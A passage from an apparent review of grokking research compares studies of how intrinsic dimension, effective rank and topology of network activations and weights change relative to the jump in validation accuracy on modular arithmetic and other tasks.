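*Less is More* says in its abstract that mean local dimension "predicts" grokking, and in its introduction that it "anticipates the onset". But in its results, the drop in mean local dimension "coincides with the start of the increasing validation accuracy". If the two start together, the drop gives no advance warning of the onset.

All the networks fit their training pairs almost perfectly, so training accuracy and training loss did not reveal which ones would generalize. The intrinsic dimension of their activations, calculated from training pairs alone, did distinguish them. The geometry of activations on the training pairs therefore contains information about performance on unseen pairs.

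The dimension also drops before validation accuracy has finished rising, so someone who saw the drop begin could reasonably expect accuracy to keep improving. They could expect the same from validation accuracy alone, because it has started to rise by then.

Checking validation accuracy also usually takes much less compute than estimating dimension, which took 48 CPU core-hours per run. With p = 197, a network that guesses at random gets about 0.5% of pairs right, or two or three out of 500. If accuracy rises to 5%, it gets about 25 right, so 500 held-out pairs are enough to notice the change. Dimension estimates would be more useful on a task where, unlike in modular addition, held-out answers are scarce.

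Forecasting the jump in validation accuracy would require a rule chosen in advance, for example that accuracy will pass 90% within 10,000 steps if the dimension falls 20% below its peak. Researchers would then have to apply the rule to new runs and count how often it missed a jump or gave a false alarm. The *Less is More* experiment does not include such a test.

In the main part of their work, Notsawo and colleagues came closer to a forecast by relating an early measurement to a later outcome, though the measurement was not intrinsic dimension. They measured oscillations in the training loss over the first 400 steps and compared them with validation accuracy after 10,000 steps. The two patterns looked similar across many settings of learning rate and weight decay.

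### Networks that did not generalize

A fall in intrinsic dimension during grokking would mean little if the dimension fell in every network during training. The comparison between networks that generalized and networks that didn't is therefore important, but the two groups often differed in other ways.

The networks in the experiment by Brown and colleagues differed in both training fraction and weight decay. The same researchers found that stronger weight decay lowered last-layer dimension in image classifiers, which suggests it could do the same in these transformers. Stronger weight decay also makes grokking happen sooner, so networks with strong weight decay are probably overrepresented among those that grokked. Some of the gap between 8.53 and 16.16 may therefore come from weight decay rather than generalization.

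The clouds could also differ in size, because a small training fraction leaves more validation pairs, and a larger cloud can give a different estimate for the same network. But a small training fraction also leaves fewer training pairs. If cloud size explained the difference, the estimates on training and validation pairs should shift in opposite directions, but they followed the same trends.

The *Less is More* comparison avoids the problem with weight decay, which was 0.01 in every run, but the training fraction still differed. A network trained on 10% of the pairs had to fit about 3,900 of them, while one trained on 50% had to fit about 19,400. The amount of data could itself affect the geometry of the activations, regardless of whether the network finds the rule.

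Some of the networks that failed to generalize in these two studies might have done so with more training. Brown and colleagues stopped after 40,000 steps, and the *Less is More* results cover 60,000, but grokking can take far more. The comparison is still useful, because if dimension and generalization are linked, the dimension should stay high until the network generalizes. However, these runs don't show whether the dimension would eventually fall in a network that never generalized.

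Changes within a single run are better evidence because the training fraction and weight decay stay the same throughout. Steady compression of the activations by weight decay is unlikely to explain the fall in dimension, because in *Less is More* networks trained from different seeds with the same training fraction and weight decay grokked at very different times, and the dimension fell when validation accuracy rose in each. If weight decay lowered the dimension independently of grokking, the falls should have come at similar steps.

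The experiment by Tang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Training on a smaller fraction of the data delayed grokking by tens of thousands of steps and delayed the fall in dimension along with it. They held the learning rate constant after the first ten steps, so a change in the learning rate can't explain the timing either.

On modular arithmetic, there is good evidence that the fall in intrinsic dimension accompanies generalization and isn't just a result of training for long enough. Its cause must occur at a different time in each network, along with the rise in accuracy. Two obvious candidates are the formation of the rule and the removal of memorized answers. An instability in training is also possible.

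A better comparison would use many seeds at one borderline setting, where some networks generalize and others don't, so that both groups have the same amount of data and the same weight decay. Bi and colleagues trained 50 networks per setting, which would suit this comparison, but they did not track intrinsic dimension during training.

### Loops and shuffled labels

Tang and colleagues were mainly interested in loops, which they looked for using persistent homology. This method connects every pair of points closer than some distance ε and fills in every triangle whose three sides are present. As ε increases, loops appear and later fill in.

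For example, take four points at the corners of a square with sides 1 unit long. When ε reaches 1, the four sides appear and form a loop. When ε reaches 1.41, the diagonals appear, triangles cover the square, and the loop disappears. The difference, 0.41, is the loop's persistence. Loops that arise by chance tend to fill in soon after they appear, while a large ring of closely spaced points produces a loop with high persistence.

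The researchers applied this to the embedding matrix, which has one point for each number from 0 to p − 1. For p = 197, the persistence of the most prominent loop stayed at about 0.08 during memorization, then rose to 0.20–0.25 as the transformers generalized. In feed-forward networks, which have no attention, it rose from about 0.08 to 0.29–0.35. A prominent loop is plausible if a network places the numbers on circles, as the network analyzed by Nanda and colleagues did.

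Tang and colleagues found the loop in the embedding matrix and the fall in dimension in the last layer. Taking the two together, they suggest that the loop becomes visible only after the activations have compressed. But the measurements come from different point clouds, so the results don't show that compressing a cloud reveals a loop that was already in it. For the feed-forward networks, Tang and colleagues reported loops but not dimension.

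They also ran a control to see whether the loop depends on generalization. They randomly shuffled a percentage of the training labels among the training pairs and left the validation labels correct. A network can only memorize the shuffled labels, because they don't follow the rule. This is a cleaner test than varying the training fraction, because the architecture, weight decay and number of training pairs stay the same.

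Transformers still grokked with up to 10% of the labels shuffled, but with 20% or more they did not generalize within 60,000 steps. The correlation between validation accuracy and the persistence of the most prominent loop in the first layer was 0.81 with 5% of the labels shuffled and 0.09 with 20% shuffled.

The loss of correlation is weak evidence on its own, since an accuracy that barely changes won't correlate well with anything. The curves over training are more convincing, because the loop grew less as the researchers shuffled more labels. In feed-forward networks, the change was more gradual. One correlation between homology and accuracy in the deepest layer was still −0.72 with half the labels shuffled, and it disappeared only when all of them were shuffled.

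However, Tang and colleagues reported only homology for this control, as they did for their analysis of the lag between accuracy and the change in geometry. The control therefore doesn't establish that intrinsic dimension stays high when a network with plenty of data only memorizes. The best evidence for that is still the flat curves in *Less is More*, although those networks had less data.

Repeating the control with TwoNN would help test whether memorized answers keep the dimension high, especially in networks that grokked with 10% of their labels shuffled. If such a network learns the rule and also memorizes the exceptions, its activations have to reflect both. A dimension that fell only partway would support this explanation, while one that fell as far as it does with correct labels would weaken it.

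### Other tasks and exceptions

None of the four groups reports a network that grokked without a fall in the dimension of its activations. But the groups used very similar tasks and architectures, so the evidence is narrow, and researchers are less likely to publish null results. Results from other settings are less uniform and are based on other measures.

Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024), in *Deep Grokking*, trained feed-forward networks with 4, 8 or 12 layers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They made the networks grok by starting with unusually large weights. They measured the numerical rank of the activations, which is the number of directions in which the activations vary by more than a tiny threshold. Numerical rank is a linear measure, so it need not change when the TwoNN estimate does.

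With small training sets, a 12-layer network's ranks began to fall as its validation accuracy began to rise, much as in the arithmetic experiments. With 7,000 training images, validation accuracy rose in two surges. The ranks fell from the start of training, rose during the first surge and fell again during the second, so better generalization did not always come with lower rank.

The dimension may have changed differently in the two surges because the network was still learning to fit its data during the first. Training accuracy was rising then too, and new features could add directions to the activations. The second surge, when the dimension fell, came after the network had fitted the training images, which is closer to grokking. If this explanation is right, a falling dimension is a sign of generalization only after the network has fitted its training data.

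Fan and colleagues also compared the ranks with the overall size of the weights. When they trained the same architecture on different amounts of data, the size of the weights decreased smoothly along nearly the same path each time, but the ranks followed different paths and changed when accuracy did. This is further evidence that the ranks don't fall just because weight decay makes all the weights smaller. Weight decay could still matter by shrinking some directions more than others.

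Tang and colleagues also examined MNIST, but again reported only homology. The most prominent loop grew slowly, with no sharp transition, and no single loop came to dominate. This isn't surprising, since images of digits have no natural circular order. The loop may therefore be specific to modular arithmetic, but these results don't show whether intrinsic dimension fell.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, trained a much deeper transformer, with 48 layers, on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 97. When they projected the embeddings onto their main directions of variation, the points spread out during memorization and then contracted onto a ring. The effective rank of the weights fell at about the time of grokking. In a control with random labels, another measure of weight complexity stayed high. These results resemble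 the rise and fall in smaller transformers, but they concern embeddings and weights, and the researchers did not estimate the intrinsic dimension of the activations.

Kam and colleagues report the closest thing to a counterexample. They trained a two-layer feed-forward network with 64 hidden units on addition modulo 47. It reached perfect validation accuracy, but the TwoNN estimate for the dimension of its learned embeddings was 68. This can't be the true dimension, because the surrounding space has only 64. It is also far above the values of 16 or more that Brown and colleagues found in networks that failed to generalize.

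The likely cause is near-ties between neighbor distances, as in the idealized solution. The estimate also grew with the network's width. When Kam and colleagues added noise to an exact solution, the estimate was inversely proportional to the amount of noise and never stabilized. For a real torus, the same procedure gave a stable value near 2.

This result doesn't directly contradict the other experiments, because it comes from 47 embedding vectors rather than activations for thousands of pairs, and from a trained network with no record of how the estimate changed during training. But it does show that a network can learn modular addition without having a low TwoNN estimate everywhere one measures it.

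## Whether the drop comes before, with or after the jump in accuracy

To say whether the drop in intrinsic dimension or the jump in accuracy came first, researchers have to pick one training step to represent each. This is awkward because both changes are spread over thousands of steps.

Published results include all three orders. Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, found that weight matrices become low-rank just as the validation loss falls. Truong found that compression ended long after the jump in accuracy, and Kazanskii found that the collapse came long before it. Most of the disagreement arises because these researchers dated different parts of a long fall, in different parts of the network. Kazanskii's result is the hardest to reconcile with the others.

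### Low-rank weights as the loss falls

Yunis and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, mostly following the set-up of Nanda and colleagues, and tracked the singular values of every weight matrix. When trained on 30% of the pairs with strong weight decay, the network grokked, and the fall in validation loss "coincides precisely with the onset of low-rank behavior". With the same data and no weight decay, the network neither generalized nor became low-rank during training. With 90% of the pairs and no weight decay, the network again generalized and became low-rank together, from the start of training.

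These comparisons support a link between low rank and generalization, but they are weaker evidence about timing. The group judged from plots averaged over three seeds that the two events coincided, and did not define the training step at which either occurred or calculate the lag between them. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026), a doctoral thesis, includes this work as a chapter and plots individual seeds separately, which is better suited to judging timing.

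"Onset" refers only to when the fall begins. If the rank starts to fall when the loss does, it could still take a very long time to finish falling.

### Truong's two clocks

Truong was concerned that researchers might measure the effective rank at the moment a network groks and report it as a property of the finished solution. That value would be too high if the rank was still falling, so Truong designed an audit that dates the jump in accuracy and the end of compression separately.

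The main experiment trained a small feed-forward network on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps. Truong rescaled the weights throughout training to keep their overall size at a chosen multiple of the size that ordinary training reaches at grokking. Different multiples made the networks grok at different speeds. The experiment used nine settings for addition and seven for multiplication, with six seeds per setting.

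The first clock gives the step at which the median validation accuracy across seeds reaches 90%. The second gives the first later step at which the embedding matrix has completed 90% of its remaining fall in effective rank. For example, if the rank is 50 at the jump and 7 at the end of training, the remaining fall is 43, and compression counts as finished when the rank reaches 7 + 4.3 = 11.3. The compression lag is the difference between the two steps. (Truong squares the singular values before calculating the effective rank, which makes weak directions count for less.)

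The first of two checks against misleading dates removes settings in which the network only partly generalizes. On addition with the smallest weight size, validation accuracy stayed near 99%, and the effective rank fell only from about 46 at the jump to 42 at the end. At the next size up, it fell from 48 to 12. Including the second clock's date for the smaller fall could have distorted the comparison across settings.

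Removing that setting is reasonable for measuring a lag, but the removed networks answered about 99% of unseen pairs correctly with an embedding matrix that had hardly compressed. High validation accuracy therefore doesn't require the embedding matrix to have a low effective rank, although getting the last 1% right may.

As a second check, Truong averages the rank over the last tenth of training and confirms that it has stopped falling. Some feed-forward networks trained with ordinary, weak weight decay grokked at a rank of about 22 and stayed there for a while. Much later, the overall size of their weights roughly doubled and the rank collapsed to about 4. If Truong had stopped these runs on the plateau, compression would have seemed complete at the jump in accuracy. The check makes this mistake less likely but can't rule it out, because the rank could still fall after a flat stretch.

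### How much compression is left at the jump

In the feed-forward networks, the effective rank at the jump in accuracy was typically 3–5 times its final value. The drop in rank came after the jump, with a median lag of 18,000 steps on addition and 17,000 on multiplication, about as long as the networks had taken to grok.

The pattern also appeared with ordinary weight decay, without the artificial control of weight size. The median rank fell from 37 at the jump to 18 at the end on addition, and from 35 to 18 on multiplication. On parity, where the network must determine whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, it fell from 23 to 3. The participation ratio of the embedding matrix was also too high at the jump, by a factor of about 2.2 on addition.

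The lag depends on how close to the final value counts as finished. When Truong required 95% of the remaining fall instead of 90%, the lag grew to about 25,000 steps. At 80% it shrank to about 11,000, and it never went below 10,000.

In one of these tests, raising the accuracy threshold from 90% to 99% lengthened the lag on addition from 18,000 to 20,000 steps. The higher threshold moved the jump later by roughly 4,000 steps, which alone would have shortened the lag, but it also moved the end of compression later by roughly 6,000. That end point moved because it is measured relative to the rank at the jump. When the jump comes later, less of the fall remains, so the rank has to get closer to its final value before compression counts as finished.

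The second clock also uses only steps after the jump, so the lag can never be negative. It is good for measuring how long compression continues, but it can't show whether most of it came before or after the jump.

Truong repeated the experiment with a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59, using seven weight sizes and three seeds for each. Sixteen of the 21 networks reached 90% validation accuracy. At the jump, the effective rank of the embedding matrix was only about 1.3 times its final value, and that of the matrix that produces the output was about 1.5 times its final value. Yet the median lag was about 27,000 steps, longer than in the feed-forward networks. The lag can therefore be long even when most of the drop is over by the time accuracy jumps, because the last part of the drop is slow.

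A similar delay appears outside arithmetic. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) examines two language-like tasks, Dyck (matching brackets) and SCAN (turning commands into sequences of actions). It tracks the gap between the two largest singular values of an attention matrix, which grows as one direction comes to dominate. On Dyck, the gap rose from about 0.03 at the start of training to as much as 1.89, but it was still small when accuracy jumped and grew mostly long afterward. Without weight decay, it never exceeded 0.14. On these tasks, then, a dominant direction resulted from continued weight decay after grokking, and the networks could generalize without it. The paper predicts the opposite order for modular arithmetic.

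### Why LayerNorm might delay compression

The transformer and the feed-forward network differ in many ways, so Truong ran another experiment to find out what determines the delay. It compared three networks under ordinary weight decay: the feed-forward network, a transformer without LayerNorm, and the same transformer with LayerNorm. LayerNorm recenters each activation vector and rescales it to a standard size.

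For each network, Truong calculated the share of the total compression that was complete by the jump:

(initial rank − rank at the jump) / (initial rank − final rank).

| Network | Share complete by the jump | Rank at the jump relative to final rank |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer without LayerNorm | 0.87 | about 1.5 times |
| Feed-forward network | 0.66 | about 1.5 times |
| Transformer with LayerNorm | 0.25 | about 3.2 times |

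Adding LayerNorm, with no other changes, moved most of the compression from before the jump in accuracy to after it. If this result holds up, the order depends partly on the architecture, and there may be no single order for grokking in general.

However, the test had low statistical power. It used few seeds and stopped at 60,000 steps, while compression in the other transformer experiment often took longer than that. If a run ends before compression finishes, its final rank is too high, and the share of compression complete by the jump looks larger than it is. The direction of the effect is more believable than the measured values, and Truong presents it that way too.

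One natural explanation for the effect is scale invariance. LayerNorm's output barely depends on the overall size of its input, so the network might reach correct answers while its embedding matrix is still high-rank, and compress it only later as the size of the weights changes. Truong fixed a test of this idea before running it. A new version of the transformer normalized the size of the embedding vectors as they entered the network but had none of LayerNorm's other features. The explanation predicted two things about this version:

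- Less than 0.40 of the compression would be complete by the jump.
- After the jump, rank would fall as the overall size of the weights grew, with a correlation below −0.30.

The correlation was −0.56, as predicted, but the share of the drop complete by the jump was 0.90, about the same as without any normalization, so Truong rejected the explanation. The test shows only that scale invariance at the input is not enough to cause the delay. LayerNorm also recenters the vectors, multiplies them by learned factors and acts at several points in the network, and any of these could cause the delay.

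### Can Yunis and Truong both be right?

Yunis and colleagues reported that the onset of low rank coincided with the drop in loss. Truong measured how long the rank took to settle, and presents the lag as a correction to their result, but the earlier result mostly concerns the start of the fall in rank and Truong's mostly concerns its end.

Truong's numbers show how both can hold. Yunis and colleagues followed the network design of Nanda and colleagues, which has no LayerNorm. In Truong's transformer without LayerNorm, 87% of the fall in the embedding matrix had happened by the jump. Truong's rule counts compression in such a network as finished only when 90% of the remaining 13% has also happened, or 98.7% of the whole fall. Most people looking at a plot of such a curve would say it had fallen by the jump, even if the last 1 or 2% took another 20,000 steps.

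The two versions of effective rank also differ, but this can't explain the disagreement. Yunis and colleagues don't square the singular values, and they use the entropy itself without converting it back into a number of directions. Both choices make their measure more sensitive to weak directions that are still disappearing, so it would tend to settle later than Truong's, not earlier.

Neither result is about intrinsic dimension. Truong tracked the activations in the transformer experiment using only linear measures, and found that they too compressed further after the jump. The audit did not estimate intrinsic dimension on any of its runs, but it cites Brown and colleagues' observation of a spike as independent evidence that a value measured at the jump can be temporary.

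### A fall that starts before the jump

An earlier paper by Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, reported that a dimension measure falls before accuracy jumps. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and measured the spectral entropy of the last-layer activations. This is the logarithm of an effective rank calculated from the variances along the principal directions, divided by its largest possible value so that it runs from 0 to 1.

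The entropy was about 0.78 at the start of training and 0.61 at the jump, and fell by another 0.04 by the end. For activations with 128 coordinates, this corresponds to about 44, 19 and 16 equally strong directions. About 88% of the fall in the number of directions had happened by the jump, close to the 87% that the later audit found for the embedding matrix of a similar network.

The paper reports that the collapse came before the jump in all ten runs, by 1,020 steps on average. That lead depends on how the paper defines both events. It dates the collapse to the first time the entropy dropped by more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps, and the jump to the step where validation accuracy reached 99%. The entropy had been declining since about step 200, more than 14,000 steps before the average jump. Accuracy must also have started rising before it reached 99%, possibly before the steep drop in entropy.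 The lead therefore shows that a steep part of the fall came before the end of the jump, but not that the fall began before accuracy started to improve.

The paper also describes the entropy as crossing a critical value of 0.609 about 1,020 steps before the jump. But 0.609 is the average entropy at the jump, so a typical network reaches it then, not earlier. On a second task, composing permutations of five objects, all ten networks grokked, but the rule detected an earlier collapse in only five. The group attributes the other five to the rule's 1,000-step window, which is long compared with how quickly those networks grokked.

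### Kazanskii's much longer lead

Kazanskii reports that the drop came a quarter of a million steps before the jump in accuracy in runs trained without the paper's penalty on dimension. These runs trained a feed-forward network on 30% of the pairs in addition modulo 97, with a weight decay of 0.1. Kazanskii tracked the participation ratio of the activations in the deepest hidden layer.

The collapse was dated to the first step at which the participation ratio fell below half its value at initialization, which was at about 15,000–25,000 steps. Grokking came at about 250,000–500,000 steps. Four of the five networks grokked within the training budget, on average at 283,400 steps, which was 264,300 steps after the collapse. On average, more than 90% of their training before grokking therefore came after the collapse.

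The grokking criterion was strict, which lengthens the lead. Validation accuracy had to stay above 99.9% for ten checks in a row, which allows at most six errors per check on the 6,587 validation pairs. A network at 99% accuracy makes about 66 errors and would not count, although most people would say from its accuracy curve that it had grokked. The lead therefore includes the time each network took to correct its last few dozen errors.

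A bigger difficulty is that Kazanskii also writes, in the same paper, that dimension in the untreated runs stays high for most of training and then collapses sharply near the jump in accuracy, most strongly in the deepest layer. This is hard to reconcile with the dimension in that layer halving after only 7% of the steps to grokking.

The dimension may have fallen twice. For instance, the participation ratio could drop from 60 to 28 early in training, stay near 28 for 250,000 steps, and then drop to 10 at the jump. The rule would then date the drop to the first fall, even though the description would fit the second. A temporary dip could also have satisfied the rule, which needs only one reading below half. In either case, the lead of 264,300 steps would not apply to the sharp collapse near the jump.

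The timing of the early halving also did little to predict when a network would grok. Across runs, the standard deviation was 2,000 steps for the halving and 33,500 for grokking. The gap between the two varied as much as the grokking step did, so there is no sign that networks whose dimension halved earlier also grokked earlier, though four runs are too few to be sure.

An early fall might be part of memorizing the training pairs. Truong and colleagues saw a similar fall in a feed-forward network trained on addition modulo 41. Its spectral entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the level at which their transformers grokked, but validation accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. They conclude that the fall isn't enough for generalization. Kazanskii's feed-forward networks needed 250,000 steps or more, so 80,000 may have been too few. But the run shows that a linear measure of activations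 can fall a long way while a network still fails on unseen pairs.

### A lag of two checkpoints

Tang and colleagues used a method that doesn't require a threshold. They calculated the changes in validation accuracy and in their persistent homology measures between consecutive checkpoints. One of these measures, the total persistence of separate components, adds up the distances at which clusters of points merge, so it falls as points bunch together. The team then shifted one series of changes against the other to find the delay at which the two matched best.

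In transformers, the topological change best matched the change in accuracy when it lagged by about 1,000 steps, while in feed-forward networks the best lag was near zero. Tang and colleagues suggest that the transformer first learns to map inputs to correct answers and then reorganizes its internal geometry.

The delay in transformers is hard to measure precisely because the group saved a checkpoint only every 500 steps. A delay of 1,000 steps is only two checkpoints, and one reported as "near zero" could be a few hundred steps. The method is also most sensitive to the steepest parts of the two curves, so it doesn't determine which curve started changing first or which took longer to settle. A partly formed geometry could already have been supporting correct answers before the geometry changed fastest.

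This lag analysis covers topology, not dimension. The 1,000-step delay is also hard to compare with the 17,000–18,000 steps in Truong's audit, because the first marks the steepest change and the second the end of a fall. Truong suggests that the topological change and the compression may be separate events, but notes that testing this would require measuring both in the same runs.

### One run, three orders

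An invented example shows how much the choice of thresholds matters. Suppose a single network produces these values:

| Training step | Validation accuracy | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 20 |
| 5,000 | 1% | 24 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 21 |
| 12,000 | 45% | 14 |
| 14,000 | 75% | 9.5 |
| 16,000 | 90% | 9 |
| 20,000 | 98% | 8 |
| 30,000 | 99.95% | 6.5 |
| 40,000 | 99.95% | 5.3 |
| 60,000 | 99.95% | 5 |

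Three rules, modeled on those above, put the events in three different orders:

| Step chosen for the fall | Step chosen for the jump | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension below half its initial value: 14,000 | Accuracy above 99.9%: 30,000 | Dimension first, by 16,000 steps |
| Steepest fall: 10,000–12,000 | Steepest rise: 10,000–12,000 | Together |
| 90% of the remaining fall complete: 40,000 | Accuracy reaches 90%: 16,000 | Accuracy first, by 24,000 steps |

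In the last row, the dimension is 9 when accuracy reaches 90% and 5 at the end, a fall of 4. Compression therefore counts as finished at 5.4, and the dimension is below that by step 40,000.

Changing the accuracy threshold alone can also reverse the order. If the drop in dimension is dated to step 14,000, when the dimension is below half its initial value, it comes before the jump in accuracy with an accuracy threshold of 99.9%. It comes after the jump with a threshold of 40%, which the network has passed by step 12,000.

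The date of the drop also depends on whether the threshold is half the peak or half the initial value. This dimension rises from 20 to 24 before it falls, as local intrinsic dimension did in *Less is More*, so the two thresholds are 12 and 10, and the dimension can cross them at different times. If the rise were larger, the dimension might lose most of its peak value without ever going below half its initial value.

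### Differences that thresholds do not explain

The studies chose very different quantities and steps:

| Study | Quantity | Step chosen for the fall | Step chosen for the jump | Reported order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yunis and colleagues | Effective rank of weight matrices | Onset, judged from plots | Drop in validation loss | Together |
| Truong, feed-forward networks | Effective rank of the embedding matrix | 90% of the remaining fall complete | 90% accuracy | Fall ends 17,000–18,000 steps after the jump |
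| Truong and colleagues | Spectral entropy of last-layer activations | Drop of more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps | 99% accuracy | Fall first, by about 1,000 steps |
| Kazanskii | Participation ratio of the deepest hidden layer | Below half the initial value | Above 99.9% accuracy, sustained | Fall first, by about 264,000 steps |
| Tang and colleagues, transformers | Persistent homology | Best match between the two series of changes | Same | Accuracy first, by about 1,000 steps |

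Truong and colleagues measured entropy every 200 steps, and Tang and colleagues saved checkpoints every 500. This spacing could noticeably affect leads and lags of about 1,000 steps, but it can't explain lags of 17,000 steps or more.

Kazanskii and Truong both used feed-forward networks, and the choice of layer may explain much of the difference between their results. Kazanskii's network gives each number an embedding vector with only 8 coordinates, so its embedding matrix can't have a rank above 8, and most of the compression has to happen in the hidden layers, which are 128 wide. Truong's embedding vectors have 128 coordinates, so the embedding matrix has far more room to compress. The two results don't contradict each other, because hidden activations could lose half their dimension early in training while an embedding matrix takes much longer to settle.

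Which layer is measured could also matter for the LayerNorm result. In Tang and colleagues' transformers, which had LayerNorm, the local intrinsic dimension of the activations dropped at the jump in accuracy. In Truong's transformer with LayerNorm, three-quarters of the compression in the embedding matrix came after the jump. If both results are typical, the activations in the last layer compress well before the embedding matrix does. But the two studies also differ in network size, task, training and measure.

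One difference looks more fundamental because the choice of threshold cannot explain it. During memorization, the linear measures of activations fell in the runs by Kazanskii and by Truong and colleagues, while nonlinear local dimension rose in *Less is More* and in the experiment by Tang and colleagues.

However, the two kinds of measure can move in opposite directions in the same network. Suppose the activations have a variance of 1 in each of ten directions, which gives a participation ratio of 10. If the variance in two of the directions grows to 20, the participation ratio falls to (40 + 8)² / (800 + 8), or about 2.9. The points still vary in all ten directions, and TwoNN can detect this if they are close enough together. If the activations for the training pairs also begin to vary slightly in new directions, the TwoNN estimate can rise while the participation ratio stays low.

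The early fall in linear measures and the later fall in intrinsic dimension may be separate events. The first would occur while the network memorizes, as a few directions come to dominate the variance. The second would occur as the network generalizes and the scatter between neighboring points becomes smaller or more regular. This is a guess, because none of the five studies in the table tracked both kinds of measure in the same run.

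For intrinsic dimension itself, the evidence on timing therefore still comes only from the modular arithmetic curves, in which the main fall begins at about the time validation accuracy starts to climb. Researchers have not yet applied anything like Truong's checks to those curves, so it is unclear how much of the fall remains when accuracy reaches 90%, or how long it takes to finish.

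## Whether the internal change is sudden or gradual

The internal change may be gradual, even though the main fall in intrinsic dimension begins at about the time validation accuracy starts to climb. Several other measurements changed well before accuracy jumped, and accuracy depends on two parts of the network that can change at different speeds.

### Encoder and readout

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, split each network into an encoder and a readout. The encoder is everything up to the last hidden layer, and turns an input x into a vector of activations φ(x). The readout is the final weight matrix W, which turns those activations into one score per possible answer:

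scores = W φ(x).

The network picks the answer with the highest score. Accuracy can therefore jump because the encoder has improved, because the readout uses the encoder's output better, or both. The intrinsic dimension of last-layer activations depends only on the encoder, so it would not change if the jump came entirely from a better readout.

Chou and colleagues tracked the encoder using the critical dimension. They grouped the activations by correct answer, projected two of the groups onto a random n-dimensional subspace, and checked whether a flat boundary still separated them. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest n at which this works at least half the time. A low value means the groups are so well separated that they stay apart even when projected onto few dimensions.

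The critical dimension depends on more than the accuracy of the best boundary. For example, suppose two groups in a plane have centers 4 units apart and a standard deviation of 1 along the line between the centers. The best boundary classifies 98% of points correctly, however far the groups spread in the perpendicular direction. If the points are projected onto a line at 45 degrees to the one between the centers, accuracy stays at 98% when the perpendicular standard deviation is 0.1 but falls to 58% when it is 10. The critical dimension is higher in the second case.

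The critical dimension is not an intrinsic dimension, despite its name. Small clusters that are far apart have a low critical dimension even if the points within each cluster vary in a hundred directions.

The second tool is a linear probe. The researchers freeze the encoder, train a new readout on the same training examples, and compare its validation accuracy with the network's own. If the probe does much better, the encoder already supports generalization and the network's readout is the bottleneck.

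### How much changes before the jump

Chou and colleagues trained a feed-forward network and a one-layer transformer on each of three tasks, with three seeds per combination. The tasks were adding two numbers a and b modulo 113, composing permutations of five objects, and sparse parity, where the answer depends on 3 of 40 bits and the network must learn which. For addition, they used only pairs with a > b, so no pair also appeared in reverse order.

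They dated the onset of grokking to the step where validation accuracy passed 5% of its eventual maximum, or 60% accuracy for parity, where guessing already gives 50%. They then calculated what share of the total fall in critical dimension had happened by that step. Across the six combinations, the share was roughly 20–80% on training examples and 5–50% on validation examples.

Chou and colleagues were testing a popular account of grokking in which the features stay nearly fixed until the jump and then start to change. Taken strictly, that account predicts almost no fall before onset, so these results are evidence against it. They conclude that the encoder improves gradually throughout training.

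The numbers support a weaker claim than "gradually" suggests. On validation examples, at least half of the fall in critical dimension came after onset. The share before onset includes the period when the network was still fitting its training data, so it doesn't show how much changed during the plateau. A continuous change can also be much faster at the jump. Suppose onset comes at step 5,000 and accuracy finishes rising at step 6,000. If half of the fall happens before onset and 40% during the rise, the critical dimension falls four times as fast, on average, during the rise as before it.

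The sparse-parity transformer is a weak case because it clearly grokked in only one of its three seeds. Its average therefore comes mostly from runs without the pattern the experiment was meant to explain.

The readout behaved differently from the encoder. At each checkpoint, Chou and colleagues estimated how well the activations would guide a new readout toward the correct answers, separately for training and validation examples. The estimate was higher for training examples, and the gap was usually largest after the network had fitted them but before grokking began. It then shrank as validation accuracy rose. In comparison networks that generalized without a long delay, the gap was much smaller. The readout was thus learning mainly from features that worked for the training examples, while the features that worked for all examples were still developing.

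Two other measures from the same analysis, the effective dimension and radius of each group of activations that share an answer, are closer to intrinsic dimension. Both fell in all the tasks and in both architectures. The effective dimension gives extra weight to the points that matter for separating the groups, so it can't be treated as a TwoNN estimate. But its fall suggests that the activations for each answer began to vary in fewer directions, and did not just shrink toward a point. The addition data had no reversed twins, so such near-duplicates can't explain the fall on addition.

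### A readout that lags by thousands of steps

In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) give more direct evidence that the readout can lag. They trained feed-forward networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31. At each checkpoint they fitted a separate readout to the hidden activations, using only the training pairs, and never put it into the network.

They chose a window from step 4,500 to step 12,000 before training 20 new networks. In every run, the network answered all its training pairs correctly throughout the window and its training loss varied by less than 8%, while its validation accuracy rose from zero to above 90%. The refitted readout reached 90% validation accuracy more than 3,000 steps before the network did. During that gap, the hidden activations already contained enough information to answer most unseen pairs, but the network's own readout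 did not yet use it well enough.

The training method was unusual because each update had a fixed length, however small the gradient was, so the weights kept moving even when the loss was flat. The lag could be shorter or longer under ordinary training.

The experiment also tracked the share of the activations' variance that depended only on a + b, which determines the correct answer. This share rose from about 2% to 12% during the window. The remaining variance at the end came from differences between pairs with the same answer or from other patterns unrelated to the sum. The low final share is not very surprising, because one theoretically ideal solution for a slightly different kind of network has a share of only 40%.

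A network can answer nearly all unseen pairs correctly while most of the variance in its activations has nothing to do with the answer. This matters for TwoNN because a point's nearest neighbors often reflect whatever varies most. If the unrelated variance is irregular, the estimated dimension could stay high well after the network can generalize. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan did not estimate intrinsic dimension, so this remains a possibility.

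### Delayed generalization on MNIST

Chou and colleagues also reexamined a well-known example of grokking on MNIST. Researchers produce the delay by multiplying the initial weights by a large factor, here 6, and training on only 1,000 of the 60,000 images. Validation accuracy eventually reaches about 80%.

Before the jump, the critical dimension rose and the linear probe's accuracy fell, so the encoder was getting worse, whereas on the arithmetic tasks the improvement was slow. The network's readout also overfitted the training images far more than the probe did. With ordinary initial weights and 10,000 images, the delay and the warning signs all disappeared.

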